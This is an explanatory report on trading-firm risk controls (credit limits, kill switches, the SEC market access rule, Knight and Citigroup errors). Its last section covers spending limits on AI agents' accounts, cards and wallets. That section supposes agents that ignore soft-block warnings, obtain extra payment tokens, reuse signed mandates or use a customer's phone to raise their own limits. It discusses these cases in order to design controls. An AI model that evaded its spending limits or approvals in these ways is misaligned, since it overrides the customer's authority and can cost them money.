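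Anyone asking to loosen a limit should name the order that requires it, explain the reason and ask for no more than that order needs. If a customer with a $10 million limit has used $8 million and wants to place a $5 million order, a new limit of $13 million is enough. Morgan Stanley's second increase left Rochdale with $225 million more than it used. The approver should confirm the explanation with someone other than the person asking, and ideally should not profit from the trade. To avoid long delays, a supervisor could approve small increases and leave larger ones to the risk department.

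FINRA's list of effective practices includes a process for requesting, approving, reviewing and documenting temporary increases in credit limits. FINRA examiners have faulted firms for failing to require approval, record the reason or make sure limits returned to their earlier values.

A temporary limit change without an end date can stay in place for more than two years, as happened with Citigroup's price-movement check. The check suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved 5 percent from its level when the order arrived. In March 2020, as the Covid pandemic made markets volatile, staff raised the figure to 15 percent. Nobody reviewed the new figure until after the error of May 2022, 26 months later. During that error, the check suspended only eight of the erroneous orders, and both regulators concluded that the 5 percent setting would have reduced the sales.

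FINRA asks firms whether they use automated controls to reverse such changes on time. At Citigroup, somebody had to remember to restore the tighter limit. An automatic expiry restores it unless somebody justifies keeping the looser one again.

The software needs a rule for customers who are still over the old limit when a temporary increase ends. Suppose the customer in the example still has $13 million of exposure when the limit drops back to $10 million. Forcing an immediate sale could cause a needless loss. The firm can instead reject orders that would add to the exposure, allow sales that reduce it, and cancel any unfilled buy orders.

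A firm should also compare the limits it has approved with those its systems use. Citigroup's auditors found one limit change that technology staff still had not made six months after it was requested. In January 2021 the firm switched off some checks in its order router because another system performed them. A software bug also disabled the router's checks on duplicates, volume and price. Nobody noticed for four months, because a check that is off produces no alerts. A harmless test order that should have failed those checks would have revealed the problem.

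Users can also get round a limit without changing it. In May 2018 a client asked Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, to move a holding from another bank. Both orders exceeded the exchange's limit of €20 million per order, so it rejected them. Citigroup's staff saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares, back to the exchange. They did not see the rejected sale until after the closing auction. The purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

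Splitting a large order is normal, and Citigroup later made its software do it automatically. But a rejection can be a sign that something else has gone wrong. Staff should review the whole transaction before sending the pieces. The firm's own limits should count the pieces together.

### What a kill switch does

A kill switch stops a trader, a customer or a whole system from trading. FIA describes it as a last resort for when other measures have failed or are not feasible, and thinks it might be redundant where the trader, the broker and the exchange all have adequate pre-trade checks. Citigroup's disabled router checks are a good argument for having one anyway, since a firm can be wrong about whether its checks are working.

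In May 2021 that router began sending about 600 orders a second for a single stock. The exchange discovered the problem at 2:27 p.m. Citigroup's support staff asked a trading desk for approval and then cancelled the parent order, which stopped the orders by 2:45. By then the router had generated 1,066,493 child orders, about three-fifths of them after the exchange noticed, assuming a steady 600 a second.

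Staff who can see a malfunction therefore need authority to stop it without first asking for permission. A simple rule helps to decide when stopping is worthwhile. If q is the probability that the system is malfunctioning, L the loss per minute if it is and keeps running, and H the cost per minute of halting it, staff should stop the system when

q × L > H

Knight lost about $10 million a minute. If halting its router had cost $100,000 a minute in lost business (an invented but plausible figure), staff should have halted it as soon as they thought a malfunction was more than 1 percent likely. This rule is crude, because a halt can have costs that last after trading resumes, but it shows why waiting for certainty is a mistake when losses are growing fast.

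FIA expects a person to decide whether to stop a system. Software reacts faster and can stop a system that breaches a limit or sends an abnormal number of orders, but it will sometimes stop one that is working properly. Firms can reduce the disruption from these false alarms by letting software stop a single strategy and leaving wider stops to people.

Orders already at the exchange may still execute after a firm blocks new ones. FIA says a kill switch typically cancels these orders too, and UK and EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel them.

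A firm can't cancel orders over a connection it has lost. Many exchanges offer "cancel-on-disconnect", where the exchange tries to cancel every order sent over a failed connection. FIA wants this service to be optional, because removing orders can increase a firm's risk. The service covers only the failed connection, so orders the firm sent over other connections remain in the market.

A firm still holds its existing positions after a kill switch stops its trading. If Knight had disconnected its router after ten minutes, it would still have had to unwind roughly $1.5 billion of unwanted positions, assuming they built up evenly. A badly timed stop can also leave a firm with half of a planned trade. Suppose a program buys $30 million of shares and then sells $30 million of futures contracts to offset the risk of the shares falling. If the switch stops the program between the two steps, the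 firm bears that risk in full.

Some kill switches still allow orders that reduce risk. Identifying these orders requires an accurate record of the firm's positions, and that record may be wrong during a malfunction. It is also unwise to let the faulty program send them, but a trader can place them through a separate system with its own pre-trade checks. FIA recommends that exchanges give firms an independent way to see and cancel their outstanding orders, which would help the trader check which orders are still open.

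### Who may stop and restart trading

FIA says both the trader and the person responsible for risk can operate a firm's own kill switch. An exchange that offers one should keep a list of the people authorised to use it and warn them what the switch will do. If a broker has stopped a customer, the customer should not be able to override the stop, for the same reason that customers may not set their own credit limits.

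Restarting deserves more caution than stopping because a mistaken restart can resume the loss, while a mistaken stop loses the firm some business. Before trading again, staff should find the cause, confirm with the exchange which orders remain and check the firm's position records against the exchange's. They can then start with a low limit and raise it as orders behave normally. They should not change a live system on a guess. Knight did so when it removed its new code, which spread the fault to the other servers.

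The trading desk loses money for every minute it is shut, so a second person should confirm that it is safe to resume. The firm also needs a record of each stop and restart. In June 2018 Citigroup's auditors warned that weaknesses in its electronic trading controls could prevent the bank from properly monitoring when staff used a kill switch and when business resumed.

### When a stop halts something essential

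One objection to kill switches is that they may also halt critical functions such as payments. This was raised in the Bank of England's AI Consortium, a forum on AI in UK finance. Suppose a company uses one program to invest its spare cash and to pay its suppliers and staff. If the program starts buying the wrong bonds and the company shuts it down, suppliers and staff also go unpaid. This harms people who had nothing to do with the fault, and the harm grows if many firms stop similar systems on the same day.

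The objection is that H in the rule above can be very large. If halting the program costs $5 million a minute and the fault costs $10 million, staff should wait until a malfunction is more likely than not. They might then hesitate during the minutes when stopping would have helped most.

One response is to make the stop narrower, so the company could block bond purchases and let approved payments continue. FIA similarly recommends that kill switches be precise enough to target an individual customer or trading system. A narrower stop works only if the company has already separated the functions, for example by giving investments and payments different accounts and credentials. Staff must also know which function is faulty. If the program is inventing suppliers and paying them, the company needs to block payments instead.

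Another reply is to keep a fallback that can take over the essential work. The company might keep a list of wages and regular bills that a person can pay through the bank's website. The fallback can be slow, as long as it can handle urgent payments. It must not rely on the same software, data or login as the system it replaces, because a fault or a stop could then disable both.

UK rules already require firms that trade by algorithm to have effective arrangements for continuing business when a trading system fails, and to test their systems fully. The PRA found that Citigroup's testing fell short because the firm tested its controls one system at a time and never followed an order through all of them. In a realistic test of a fallback, a firm would switch off the main system during a quiet period and its staff would make the day's essential payments without it.

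## How well the controls work

Regulators have published the most about which pre-trade checks firms have. There is much less evidence on how many errors the checks stop. The most detailed statistical study of the market access rule measured the cost of trading rather than errors.

### Why prevented errors are hard to count

The public record of pre-trade checks consists mostly of failures. When a check blocks a mistyped order, the trader corrects it. The firm may keep a log, but the market access rule does not require it to publish how many orders it blocked or how many of them were mistakes. But an error that moves prices or costs a firm millions may end up in the news or in a regulator's settlement.

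The number of errors that become public in a year, F, depends on three unknowns:

F = N × (1 − b) × r

The number of public failures is F = N(1 − b)r, where N is the number of errors firms make, b is the share that checks block, and r is the share of the rest that becomes public. Suppose firms make 1,000 serious errors, checks block 98 percent of them, and a quarter of the other 20 become public. Outsiders would see five failures. They would also see five if firms made 100 errors, checks blocked 80 percent, and the same share of the rest became public. A fall in F could therefore mean better checks, fewer errors or less publicity.

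Probably only a small share of control failures becomes public. Few outsiders would have known about most of Merrill Lynch's requests to cancel erroneous trades without the investigation that followed.

Even with a full log, how well a control appears to work depends on what is counted. In Citigroup's 2022 basket error, hard blocks stopped 17 percent of the orders but 56 percent of their value, so the blocks look weak by number of orders and moderately good by value. Neither figure includes what the firm's later checks stopped.

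### Cancelled trades before and after the rule

Exchanges can cancel trades made at obviously wrong prices. These cancellations are the closest thing to a public count of the errors that got past pre-trade checks.

*"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017), a paper from the SEC's economic staff, studies price bands by comparing cancelled trades in four periods between 2010 and 2014. The bands stop a US stock from trading more than a set percentage away from a reference price, normally its average over the previous five minutes. They replaced simpler single-stock circuit breakers in stages in 2013 and 2014.

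In the summer of 2013, the daily number of cancelled trades was significantly lower than in early 2010 or in the four months to April 2013. By the summer of 2014, it was higher than in the four months to April 2013. Cancelled trades also fell in 2013 for smaller companies' shares, which the bands did not yet cover. The market access rule was in force in all of these periods except early 2010, so it cannot easily explain a fall followed by a rise.

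The count has other weaknesses as a measure of brokers' checks. The database did not record why each trade was cancelled, so the totals may include trades that were not errors. A single unusual day can also distort the totals. After the flash crash of 6 May 2010, exchanges and FINRA agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities.

The rules on which trades an exchange may cancel have also changed. In September 2010 the SEC approved more uniform standards for errors that affect many stocks. In September 2022 it let one exchange limit its reviews of erroneous trades during regular hours, when the price bands apply, and another exchange proposed to do the same, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2022). Cancellations could therefore fall after 2022 even if brokers let through as many errors as before.

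The SEC adopted the market access rule five months after single-stock circuit breakers were introduced in June 2010. Moise and Flaherty cite a 2016 study by Brogaard and Roshak, who found that the circuit breakers reduced extreme events in US markets but made prices somewhat less efficient. A simple comparison of the years before and after 2011 would therefore count some of the circuit breakers' effect as an effect of brokers' checks.

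### Trading costs after naked access ended

On 30 November 2011, brokers had to start checking customers' orders against credit and capital thresholds before sending them to a market. In *Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity*, Chakrabarty, Jain, Shkilko and colleagues studied US share trading around that date and found that the checks slowed orders, drove out some strategies that depended on speed and reduced the cost of trading.

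A delay can make trading cheaper by protecting market makers from faster traders. Suppose a market maker offers to sell shares at $20.01, and news arrives that makes them worth $20.05. A very fast trader can buy at $20.01 before the market maker withdraws the offer, and the market maker loses 4 cents a share. Market makers charge everyone slightly more to cover such losses. If the fast trader's order must first pass a broker's check, the market maker has more time to update its price, loses less often and can charge less.

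The sample was 120 stocks, 40 each from large, medium and small companies, over 80 trading days from October 2011 to January 2012. The researchers estimated how each measure changed after 30 November, allowing for the general trend and differences between stocks. Most estimates also allowed for price, volatility and trading volume. The main results are in the *Internet Appendix to "Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity"*.

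| Measure | Change after 30 November 2011 |
|---|---|
| Price move against the market maker in the 15 seconds after a trade | down 0.007 percentage points, from an average of 0.044 percent |
| Cost of trading at once instead of waiting for a better price | down 0.004 percentage points, from an average of 0.067 percent |
| Number of quotes | down about 24 percent |
| Number of trades | down about 15 percent |
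| Share of trades that hit a new best quote after 100 to 200 microseconds | down 2.1 percentage points |

The averages cover the whole four months. On a $10,000 trade, the cost of trading immediately was about $6.70 and fell by about 40 cents, or 6 percent. An earlier version of the research put the fall at 9.6 percent, according to Themis Trading's *More Academic Evidence That High Quote Rates Hurt Market Quality* (2013). Market makers' earnings after price moves did not change, so the saving went to the people who traded with them.

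The appendix also reports several tests of whether the rule caused these changes. The researchers repeated the calculation around 30 November 2012, when no new provision took effect, and found no significant change in price moves after trades, so an ordinary year-end effect is unlikely.

Another test compared the 80 medium and small US companies with 80 Canadian companies of similar size whose shares did not trade in the United States. Compared with the Canadian stocks, the US stocks had about 16 percent fewer trades and 27 percent fewer quotes after the change. A rougher measure of trading costs, calculated from daily high and low prices, fell by 0.26 percentage points in the United States and 0.09 points in Canada, so about a third of the US improvement also happened in a market where the rule did not apply. The rest is reasonable evidence that the rule had an effect, although the comparison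 leaves out the largest US companies because too few Canadian ones were large enough.

The appendix shows no similar benefit in July 2011, when firms had to start checking individual orders for errors. A-Team Insight's *Not Much Ado About …*, a blog post from the day of the deadline, described a lack of fanfare and inferred that most firms had found a way to comply. If many brokers already had these checks, the deadline would have added little delay. The result doesn't show whether the checks caught mistakes, because a mistyped order that never reaches the market doesn't affect that day's trading costs.

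The same problem limits what the November result can show about errors. A delay alone, with no limit applied, could have made trading cheaper in the same way. A threshold that prevents one disastrous loss in ten years could also be very valuable without affecting average costs over four months. Trading became cheaper even though Knight still had no firm-wide capital threshold.

Even if average costs fell, the rule could also be unfair to customers who lost business to their own brokers. Soon after the rule was adopted, Adam Afshar, head of the trading firm Hyde Park Global Investments, warned that it could create a two-tier market in which brokers traded fast and their customers traded slowly, according to Markets Media's *Market Access Rule Debated*.

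### What examiners find inside firms

For a 2012 study, the Chicago Fed interviewed more than 30 people from technology suppliers, brokers, trading firms, exchanges and clearing houses. Most of the trading firms that built their own systems applied fewer pre-trade checks to some strategies than to others, because checks take time. A few put new strategies into use within minutes by adjusting old code. Some brokers relied entirely on the exchange's checks, which might not stop every bad order.

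Out-of-control algorithms were more common than the researchers had expected. In the study, every exchange, two-thirds of the firms trading with their own money and two of the four brokers that settle trades for others had experienced at least one. One trading firm added more checks after its first incident, but a bug introduced while fixing the faulty code caused a second.

The study also found that sometimes nobody could see a trading firm's whole exposure. A firm might use several brokers and exchanges, each of which saw only part of its trading, and some firms could not calculate their own total exposure. One exchange could detect an algorithm that moved prices sharply but not one that slowly built up a position.

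The sample was small and included futures firms, which the market access rule does not cover, but the study gives rough proportions of firms that had experienced a failure. FINRA's published examination findings list the weaknesses but not how many firms had each one.

The table compares the weaknesses that FINRA listed in 2022 with those in its lists for 2025 and 2026.

| Weakness | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 |
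|---|---|---|---|
| Missing limits or error checks | yes | yes | yes |
| Unreasonable capital or credit limits | yes | yes | yes |
| No evidence that the limits were reasonable | yes | yes | yes |
| Limit changes during the day without approval, a recorded reason or a return to the old value | yes | yes | yes |
| Reliance on suppliers' tools without proper investigation | yes | yes | yes |
| Separate control systems never considered together | not listed | yes | yes |
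| Some types of order left out of price checks | not listed | yes | yes |
| No proper record of the annual review | not listed | yes | yes |

In 2022, some bond-trading firms that had let a trading venue set their limits did not know what those limits were and could not monitor how much of them they had used during the day. The firms may have looked compliant because a limit existed, but they had no basis for deciding whether it suited their business.

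Several of the weaknesses have already caused trouble. Knight's price collar did not cover orders meant for the opening auction, and FINRA still finds firms that exclude certain aggressively priced orders from their checks. Merrill Lynch set its limits too high to stop damaging trades, and examiners still report unreasonable limits a decade after its penalty.

The lists show that these problems persist, but not whether they are becoming more or less common. FINRA might find a defect at five firms one year and 50 the next and describe it in the same words. Much of the wording is identical in 2025 and 2026, so some entries may be reminders rather than new findings. The extra entries since 2022 could also reflect closer examination.

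In August 2025, the UK's FCA published *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, which covered ten firms that trade with their own money. The FCA assessed them against the UK version of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589. It described such firms as a major source of liquidity that can significantly affect prices. Their controls therefore matter to investors who never deal with them directly.

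The firms had improved since the FCA's previous review in 2018. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA multi-firm review findings of algorithmic trading controls under MiFID* (2025), a law firm's summary, highlighted better self-assessments and validation. According to Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*, most firms understood their obligations well, but the review found shortcomings in governance, testing and the deployment of algorithms. Global Trading's *FCA flags gaps in algo governance, testing and surveillance* reported that the FCA considered some of the weaknesses material.

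The FCA went further with two of the ten firms and required attestations, formal statements that it uses to make sure firms correct their shortcomings. *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA's reply to a freedom-of-information request, gives the number. Ten firms are too small a sample to give a failure rate for the industry, but they show that firms could still fall short of a detailed rule that had been in force for more than seven years.

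### Penalties and incentives

Penalties are a poor measure of how often controls fail. Regulators tend to investigate after an error becomes visible, and the number of cases depends on both their priorities and firms' conduct. An investigation can still uncover defects that had not yet caused a loss. For example, Goldman Sachs calculated how much of its capital threshold it had used at half-hour intervals.

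Some lawyers think that firms have also had to read penalty cases against other firms to learn what this broad rule requires. Law360's *10 Years On, SEC's Market Access Rule Still Lacks Clarity* calls the rule's first ten years "a textbook example" of this practice, known as regulation by enforcement. It is a drawback of the flexibility that most commenters had welcomed in 2010. The Merrill Lynch case, for example, gave other firms a much clearer idea of what an unreasonable order limit looks like, but only after the damage had occurred.

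The size of a penalty matters most when other people bear the damage from an error. Knight's penalty was much smaller than its trading loss, so it already had a strong financial reason to prevent the fault. Much of the damage from Merrill's errors fell on others in the market, and a firm in that position may need the threat of a penalty to justify tighter limits.

The UK fined Citigroup £61.7 million for failings connected with its 2022 error, more than the $48 million the firm lost on the trades. Knight, Morgan Stanley, Goldman and Merrill together paid the SEC $35.5 million. The cases differ too much to show whether UK or US fines deterred more errors.

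### What the checks cost

The SEC's latest estimates put the direct cost of the rule at about $46 million a year for the whole industry. PolicyRisk's *SEC Proposes Extending Broker Risk Management Record-Keeping* (2025) summarises the figures, which the SEC issued when it sought to extend the rule's paperwork requirements:

- 500 broker-dealers each spend about 160 hours a year on compliance, or 80,000 hours in total;
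- at about $448 an hour, the staff time costs $35.8 million;
- outside hardware and software costs about $20,500 per firm, or $10.25 million in total.

This comes to roughly $92,000 per firm. There are far fewer firms than the 1,375 the SEC expected the rule to cover in 2010, so the industry totals from the two dates are not directly comparable.

An average of 160 hours, or four weeks' work for one person, is believable for a small broker with a few customers but much less so for a bank with many trading desks. Citigroup's London desk alone had order checks in several systems, a monitoring team and a risk committee, so the average is a poor guide to what a large firm spends.

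The estimate also leaves out some costs, such as the profit a customer loses when a check blocks a valid order and the trades that fast firms stop making because an extra check slows them down. The saving that Chakrabarty and colleagues found for other traders at least partly offsets these costs, but nobody has measured all of these effects together.

The direct cost looks small next to Knight's loss. If the rule prevented one such loss every ten years, it would save roughly as much as the SEC estimates the whole industry spends on compliance. A firm paying the average $92,000 would break even if its controls reduced its yearly chance of losing $460 million by 1 in 5,000. A large firm spending $5 million a year would need a reduction of about 1 in 92.

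These comparisons are made from a firm's point of view. Much of Knight's loss was a gain for the traders on the other side, so society lost less than $460 million. But the comparisons also leave out harm to investors who traded at distorted prices and the risk that a broker's failure spreads to other firms.

### How the known cases divide

On a favourable reading of the record, errors since 2012 have mostly been smaller than Knight's, or firms have caught part of them. Citigroup's 2022 error best supports this reading, because several layers of checks together stopped nearly all of the mistake despite weak warnings and missing limits.

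The smaller losses in the other cases are weak evidence that brokers' own checks improved. Exchanges limited the harm from Goldman's and Merrill's errors by cancelling trades afterwards, and Morgan Stanley's staff raised the limit that would have kept the Apple purchases smaller.

Losses also vary greatly with luck. Citigroup's order sold a broad basket slowly through an algorithm, while Knight's router bought and sold at full speed. A smaller loss may be due more to the type of order than to the controls.

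Knight had been subject to the rule for at least a year before its loss, and examiners kept finding familiar defects long afterwards. A legal duty therefore does not guarantee working checks. Knight's loss does not show that the checks themselves are ineffective, because the firm lacked the ones that would have contained the fault.

Citigroup's London business is a similar counterexample from outside the United States. It was subject to more detailed rules than US firms, but it had no hard block on the value of a whole basket. Even with more specific rules, someone still had to ask which error the existing checks would miss.

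Errors can also begin outside the firm. In May 2012, ten months after the first checks became compulsory, a technical fault at Nasdaq delayed the start of trading in Facebook's newly listed shares. Some investors could not tell whether their orders had gone through and entered them repeatedly. The Swiss bank UBS reportedly lost more than $350 million because of the fault, according to the Chicago Fed, and Knight reportedly lost $35.4 million. A broker that assumes unconfirmed orders were not filled can build up a large position even if its own trading software has no fault.

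The evidence is much stronger for individual checks than for the market access rule as a whole. A hard limit will limit the losses from many errors if it covers every order, counts exposure correctly and is set well below an amount that would ruin the firm, because it blocks orders that would exceed it. But no published data show how many such errors the rule has prevented, and examiners' findings give good reason to doubt that every firm's limits meet those conditions.

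Regulators could reduce the uncertainty about how well the controls work without publishing any firm's trading secrets. They could collect yearly counts of blocked orders, overrides and requests to cancel trades, and ask firms to record which blocked orders were mistakes. Firms could also send deliberately faulty orders through a copy of their systems and report how many the checks failed to stop. FINRA already recommends that firms test whether their limits would stop erroneous orders in different scenarios, such as a large order in a stock that rarely trades. Running the same scenarios each year would show whether the checks were improving, even in years without a public failure.

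## Spending limits on AI agents' accounts, cards and wallets

Brokers and payment firms now let customers give money to an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to act on someone's behalf. Most of these products include a spending limit, a ceiling that the account, card or wallet enforces whatever the agent tries to do. The limits differ in what counts toward them and who can change them.

### Robinhood's trading account

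On 27 May 2026 the US retail broker Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents of their choice to its systems. The agents connect through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets an AI program operate other software. Robinhood (2026) announced one product for trading and another for card purchases.

For trading, the customer opens and funds a separate account, and the agent can place orders only in that account. If a customer has $40,000 at Robinhood and moves $1,000 into the agent's account, the agent cannot buy $1,500 of shares, even if it misreads its instructions.

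The deposit, like a broker's limit on current positions, limits how much the agent can hold at once but not how much it can trade. An agent with $1,000 that bought and sold 20 times in a day would make about $20,000 of purchases. If it lost 0.5 percent on each round trip, the customer would lose about $95.

According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can read the balances, positions, order history and account numbers of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. This lets it answer questions about the whole portfolio, but the customer in the example shares the details of $40,000 to let the agent trade $1,000. Robinhood warns that the data leaves its security environment once the customer shares it with an AI provider.

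The agent does not appear to have any direct way to raise its own spending limit. Robinhood's guide *Trading with your agent*, written when agents could trade only shares, lists ten of the tools available to an agent. They include tools for reading quotes and placing and cancelling orders, but none for moving money between accounts.

One of the tools simulates an order and returns any warnings, and another places the order. Unless Robinhood's software requires the simulation, these warnings are a soft block that the agent itself can ignore.

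Customers can ask to review each order before the agent places it, or let it trade without their confirmation. They get a notification of each trade and can disconnect the agent with one tap. The notifications are post-trade monitoring, so a customer who is asleep or at work may see them too late. Disconnecting the agent leaves the customer with whatever it has already bought.

Robinhood states in its terms that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents, and that the customer assumes all risk for the agents' orders. It offers to investigate a trade that looks wrong by comparing the customer's request with what the agent did. This could reveal that the agent bought the wrong company's shares, an error that a limit on the amount would miss, but only after the trade.

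### Robinhood's card

The agent shops with a virtual card, a separate card number linked to the customer's Robinhood credit card. According to Robinhood's support guide *Agentic Credit Card*, the customer can approve each purchase in Robinhood's banking app or let the agent buy without approval, which requires setting a monthly limit.

Suppose the monthly limit is $500 and the agent has spent $420. It finds a $60 pair of headphones, reaches the shop's checkout page and fetches the card number from Robinhood. The shop submits the charge, which would bring the total to $480, so the card accepts it. If the agent then tries to buy a $40 book, the total would be $520, and the card should decline the charge.

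The customer sets the limit and can change it in the app. The agent can read the card's settings, but Robinhood's guide doesn't describe any way for it to change them. These controls depend on keeping the agent out of the app, because an agent that could operate the customer's unlocked phone might be able to approve its own purchases or raise the limit.

A monthly limit of $500 lets the agent spend the full amount on the first morning. If the limit resets at the start of each calendar month, the agent can also spend $500 on 31 January and another $500 the next day. The two controls Robinhood describes do not restrict where the agent shops, so a dishonest shop could take the whole amount.

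A customer who approves each purchase does not have to set a monthly limit, which is reasonable for a few purchases a month. But if the agent asks for approval 30 times a day, the customer may start to approve requests without reading them, as Citigroup's traders did with their pop-ups. There would then be no compulsory limit on how much the agent could spend.

Robinhood gives its card agent much less information than it gives its trading agent. The card agent can see the details and transactions of the cards assigned to it, but nothing else in the customer's Robinhood account.

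### What has changed since May

At first, Robinhood's agents could trade only shares. The company soon added options, according to the technology news site The Information, and later crypto, according to Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading*. The comparison website Finder lists the remaining restrictions. Agents cannot place orders that combine several options contracts, and they cannot transfer, lend or stake crypto (staking locks it up to earn a return). They also cannot yet trade futures or event contracts, which pay out depending on whether something happens.

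The ban on crypto transfers is an important control because the customer usually has no way to recover crypto that an agent sends to a stranger. If the agent buys the wrong cryptocurrency, the customer still owns it and can sell it.

Options make a loss of the whole deposit more likely. If an agent puts $1,000 into a broad share fund and the market falls 5 percent, the customer loses $50, but if the agent spends the $1,000 on options that expire worthless, the customer loses all of it. A customer who chose the deposit amount when agents could buy only shares therefore has good reason to reconsider it.

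In late September 2026 Robinhood introduced agents that run inside its own app, so customers no longer need to connect their own. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that all of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers would get access and could choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Customers can limit how much the agent trades at a time, which is equivalent to a broker's maximum order value. With a limit of $100, a mistaken order for $1,000 would fail, but ten orders for $100 each would pass if the deposit covered them.

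Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, says that agents inside the app need approval for each trade by default. Finder reports that Robinhood is still introducing approvals for outside agents and that some customers don't have them yet. Those customers can tell the agent to ask first, but this works only if the agent obeys. An approval step in Robinhood's software would hold the order even if the agent didn't ask.

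Approvals are also hard to combine with unattended trading. Robinhood plans a feature called Loops, which would let an agent trade continuously or on a schedule, for example overnight. Roberts described Loops as part of the September launch, while Robinhood's product page lists them as "coming soon". A customer who wants an agent to trade at 3 a.m. has to turn approvals off or accept that orders will wait until morning. With approvals off, the customer's only protections are the size of the deposit and any limit on individual trades.

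The number of customers using agents is still small compared with Robinhood's total. Roberts reported more than 150,000 customers with agent accounts, and Finder reported about 200,000, with over $1.6 billion of trading in total, or about $8,000 per account. Roberts also reported that agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day. That figure probably includes requests for prices and account information, because 30 million trades would average only $53 each even if the whole $1.6 billion had been traded in a single day.

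### Which broker must check an agent's orders

An agent's order for shares passes through several firms. According to Robinhood's (2026) order-routing report for the last quarter of 2025, Robinhood Financial, which deals with customers, sends their orders to its affiliate Robinhood Securities, which then sends them to outside market makers. In the next quarter's report, Robinhood (2026) named Virtu Americas, G1 Execution Services, Jane Street and Hudson River Trading among these market makers. Virtu's parent company bought KCG, the successor to Knight Capital, in 2017.

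The market access rule does not apply to Robinhood Financial on this route, because the firm reaches the markets through other brokers. Robinhood Securities would need controls under the rule only for orders it sends directly to an exchange or alternative trading system, because sending an order to a market maker is not in itself market access.

The duty therefore usually falls on the market maker, and only if it passes the order on to one of those markets. If it instead sells the customer shares it already owns, the order may never reach such a market. US-listed options, by contrast, trade on exchanges, so some broker with exchange access must check every order. The rule covers only securities, so it does not apply to card purchases or to ordinary crypto trades through Robinhood Crypto, which is a separate company.

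The rule's required checks would do little to protect a customer from an agent. A market maker can set one credit threshold for all orders from Robinhood Securities. If that threshold were $500 million, an agent that wasted $5,000 would use 0.001 percent of it. The threshold protects the market maker against a failure by Robinhood, and other firms against the consequences. A price collar might help the customer by blocking a purchase at an absurd price, but it would not block the purchase of the wrong company's shares at a sensible price.

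The deposit limit protects both Robinhood and the customer. Robinhood's chief executive told Congress that Robinhood Securities submits customers' trades to clearing houses after market makers execute them (Tenev, 2021). A clearing firm has to settle those trades even if the customer cannot pay, so Robinhood has its own reason to stop an agent from spending more than the account holds. It has less reason to stop an agent from trading badly within that limit, because market makers pay Robinhood for orders and frequent trading can bring in revenue even when the customer loses money.

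Robinhood's terms determine who bears a loss between it and its customers, but they cannot remove a broker's duties under the market access rule. Lawyers at the firm Husch Blackwell wrote on LexBlog that it is unsettled whether an agent that trades for a retail customer is giving investment advice and, if so, which company counts as the adviser. Roberts reported Robinhood's view that hosting agents is not advice and that relying on one is like asking a friend or the internet. The comparison fits an agent that makes suggestions better than one that places orders, since a friend does not normally have access to the customer's account.

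In June 2026 two House Democrats, Foster and Sherman (2026), wrote to the SEC that agentic trading raised serious questions about investor protection and brokers' responsibilities. Finder reported that they asked for a reply by 31 July.

### Signed mandates

A card number is a crude way to let an agent pay, because anyone who obtains the number can try it at any shop. Several payment firms have designed permissions that limit whom the agent can pay and when, as well as how much.

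Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025. It uses mandates, which are digital records of what the customer has authorised. The customer signs a mandate with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the agent changes a $200 limit to $2,000, the signature no longer matches the mandate.

Suppose a customer wants a winter coat for no more than $200, from either of two shops, by Friday. As Google first published the protocol, the purchase would go roughly as follows:

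1. The agent drafts an "intent mandate" with these conditions, and the customer signs it.
2. The agent finds a coat for $180. The shop prepares a cart and signs it, which commits the shop to that coat at that price.
3. If the customer is present, they look at the cart and sign it too. If they are away, the agent relies on the intent mandate they have already signed.
4. A "payment mandate" tells the card network and the customer's bank that an agent took part and whether the customer was present.
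5. The bank approves or declines the payment.

The customer sets the limit here, and the agent cannot change it without a new signature. The signature proves what the customer agreed to but does not stop a payment. The limit is enforced only if someone who can refuse the payment, such as the shop, its payment processor or the bank, compares the cart with the mandate. If the shop skips the comparison and the bank sees only a charge of $250 on a valid card, the payment may still go through. The signed mandate would then help the customer dispute the charge.

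Software can also test some conditions more reliably than others. In the protocol's first version, an intent mandate combined a plain-language description with separate fields, such as a list of permitted shops and an expiry time. A program can compare a shop's name with the list exactly, but a description such as "a warm coat for under $200 including delivery" needs interpretation, and another AI system interpreting it might make the same mistake as the agent.

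An agent could also spend more than the customer intended by using a mandate twice. It might present the $200 mandate to both shops within a second, and each shop would see a valid signature and a price within the limit. Preventing this requires a shared record of used mandates, and the money must be reserved in that record before either purchase goes ahead, as with simultaneous orders at a broker.

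### Restricted payment tokens

The payment company Stripe builds the spending limit into the payment credential. In September 2025 it introduced "shared payment tokens", which it first used for purchases inside ChatGPT. A token stands in for the customer's card and works with only one seller, up to a maximum amount and until an expiry time.

In a typical purchase, the customer chooses a saved card and confirms an order for $75. The company that runs the agent asks Stripe for a token that allows the shop to charge up to $75 within, say, the next hour. The company passes the token to the shop, which asks Stripe to charge it. Stripe refuses if the amount is too high, the hour has passed or a different seller submits the token. Neither the agent nor the shop needs to see the card number.

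Because Stripe processes the payment, it can apply the limit even if the shop is careless or dishonest. This makes the limit more dependable than a mandate that several firms have to check. A thief who stole the token could not spend it at another shop, and the shop could not take more than $75.

The customer confirms the purchase, but the company running the agent sets the figures on the token. The agent cannot change a token that Stripe has already issued, but it may be able to get another. If the company's software lets the AI model request tokens without the customer's confirmation, the model could obtain ten valid tokens for $75 each. The company therefore needs a program outside the model's control that counts all tokens against a total spending limit and issues each one only after the customer has confirmed the order.

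Visa and Mastercard announced similar products in April 2025. Both replace the card number with a token for use by a particular agent. Visa said customers would be able to set spending limits and conditions, and that it would receive purchase information in real time to help apply them. A card network is a useful place for such a check because it can add up a card's purchases across many shops, which no single shop can do. It does not see payments made from a bank account or on another network.

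### Wallets that refuse to pay

A crypto wallet is software that uses a secret key to sign payments on a blockchain, a shared record of who owns what. An agent with unrestricted use of the key can spend everything in the wallet. To prevent this, the wallet's designers can put a spending limit in the service that signs payments or in a program on the blockchain.

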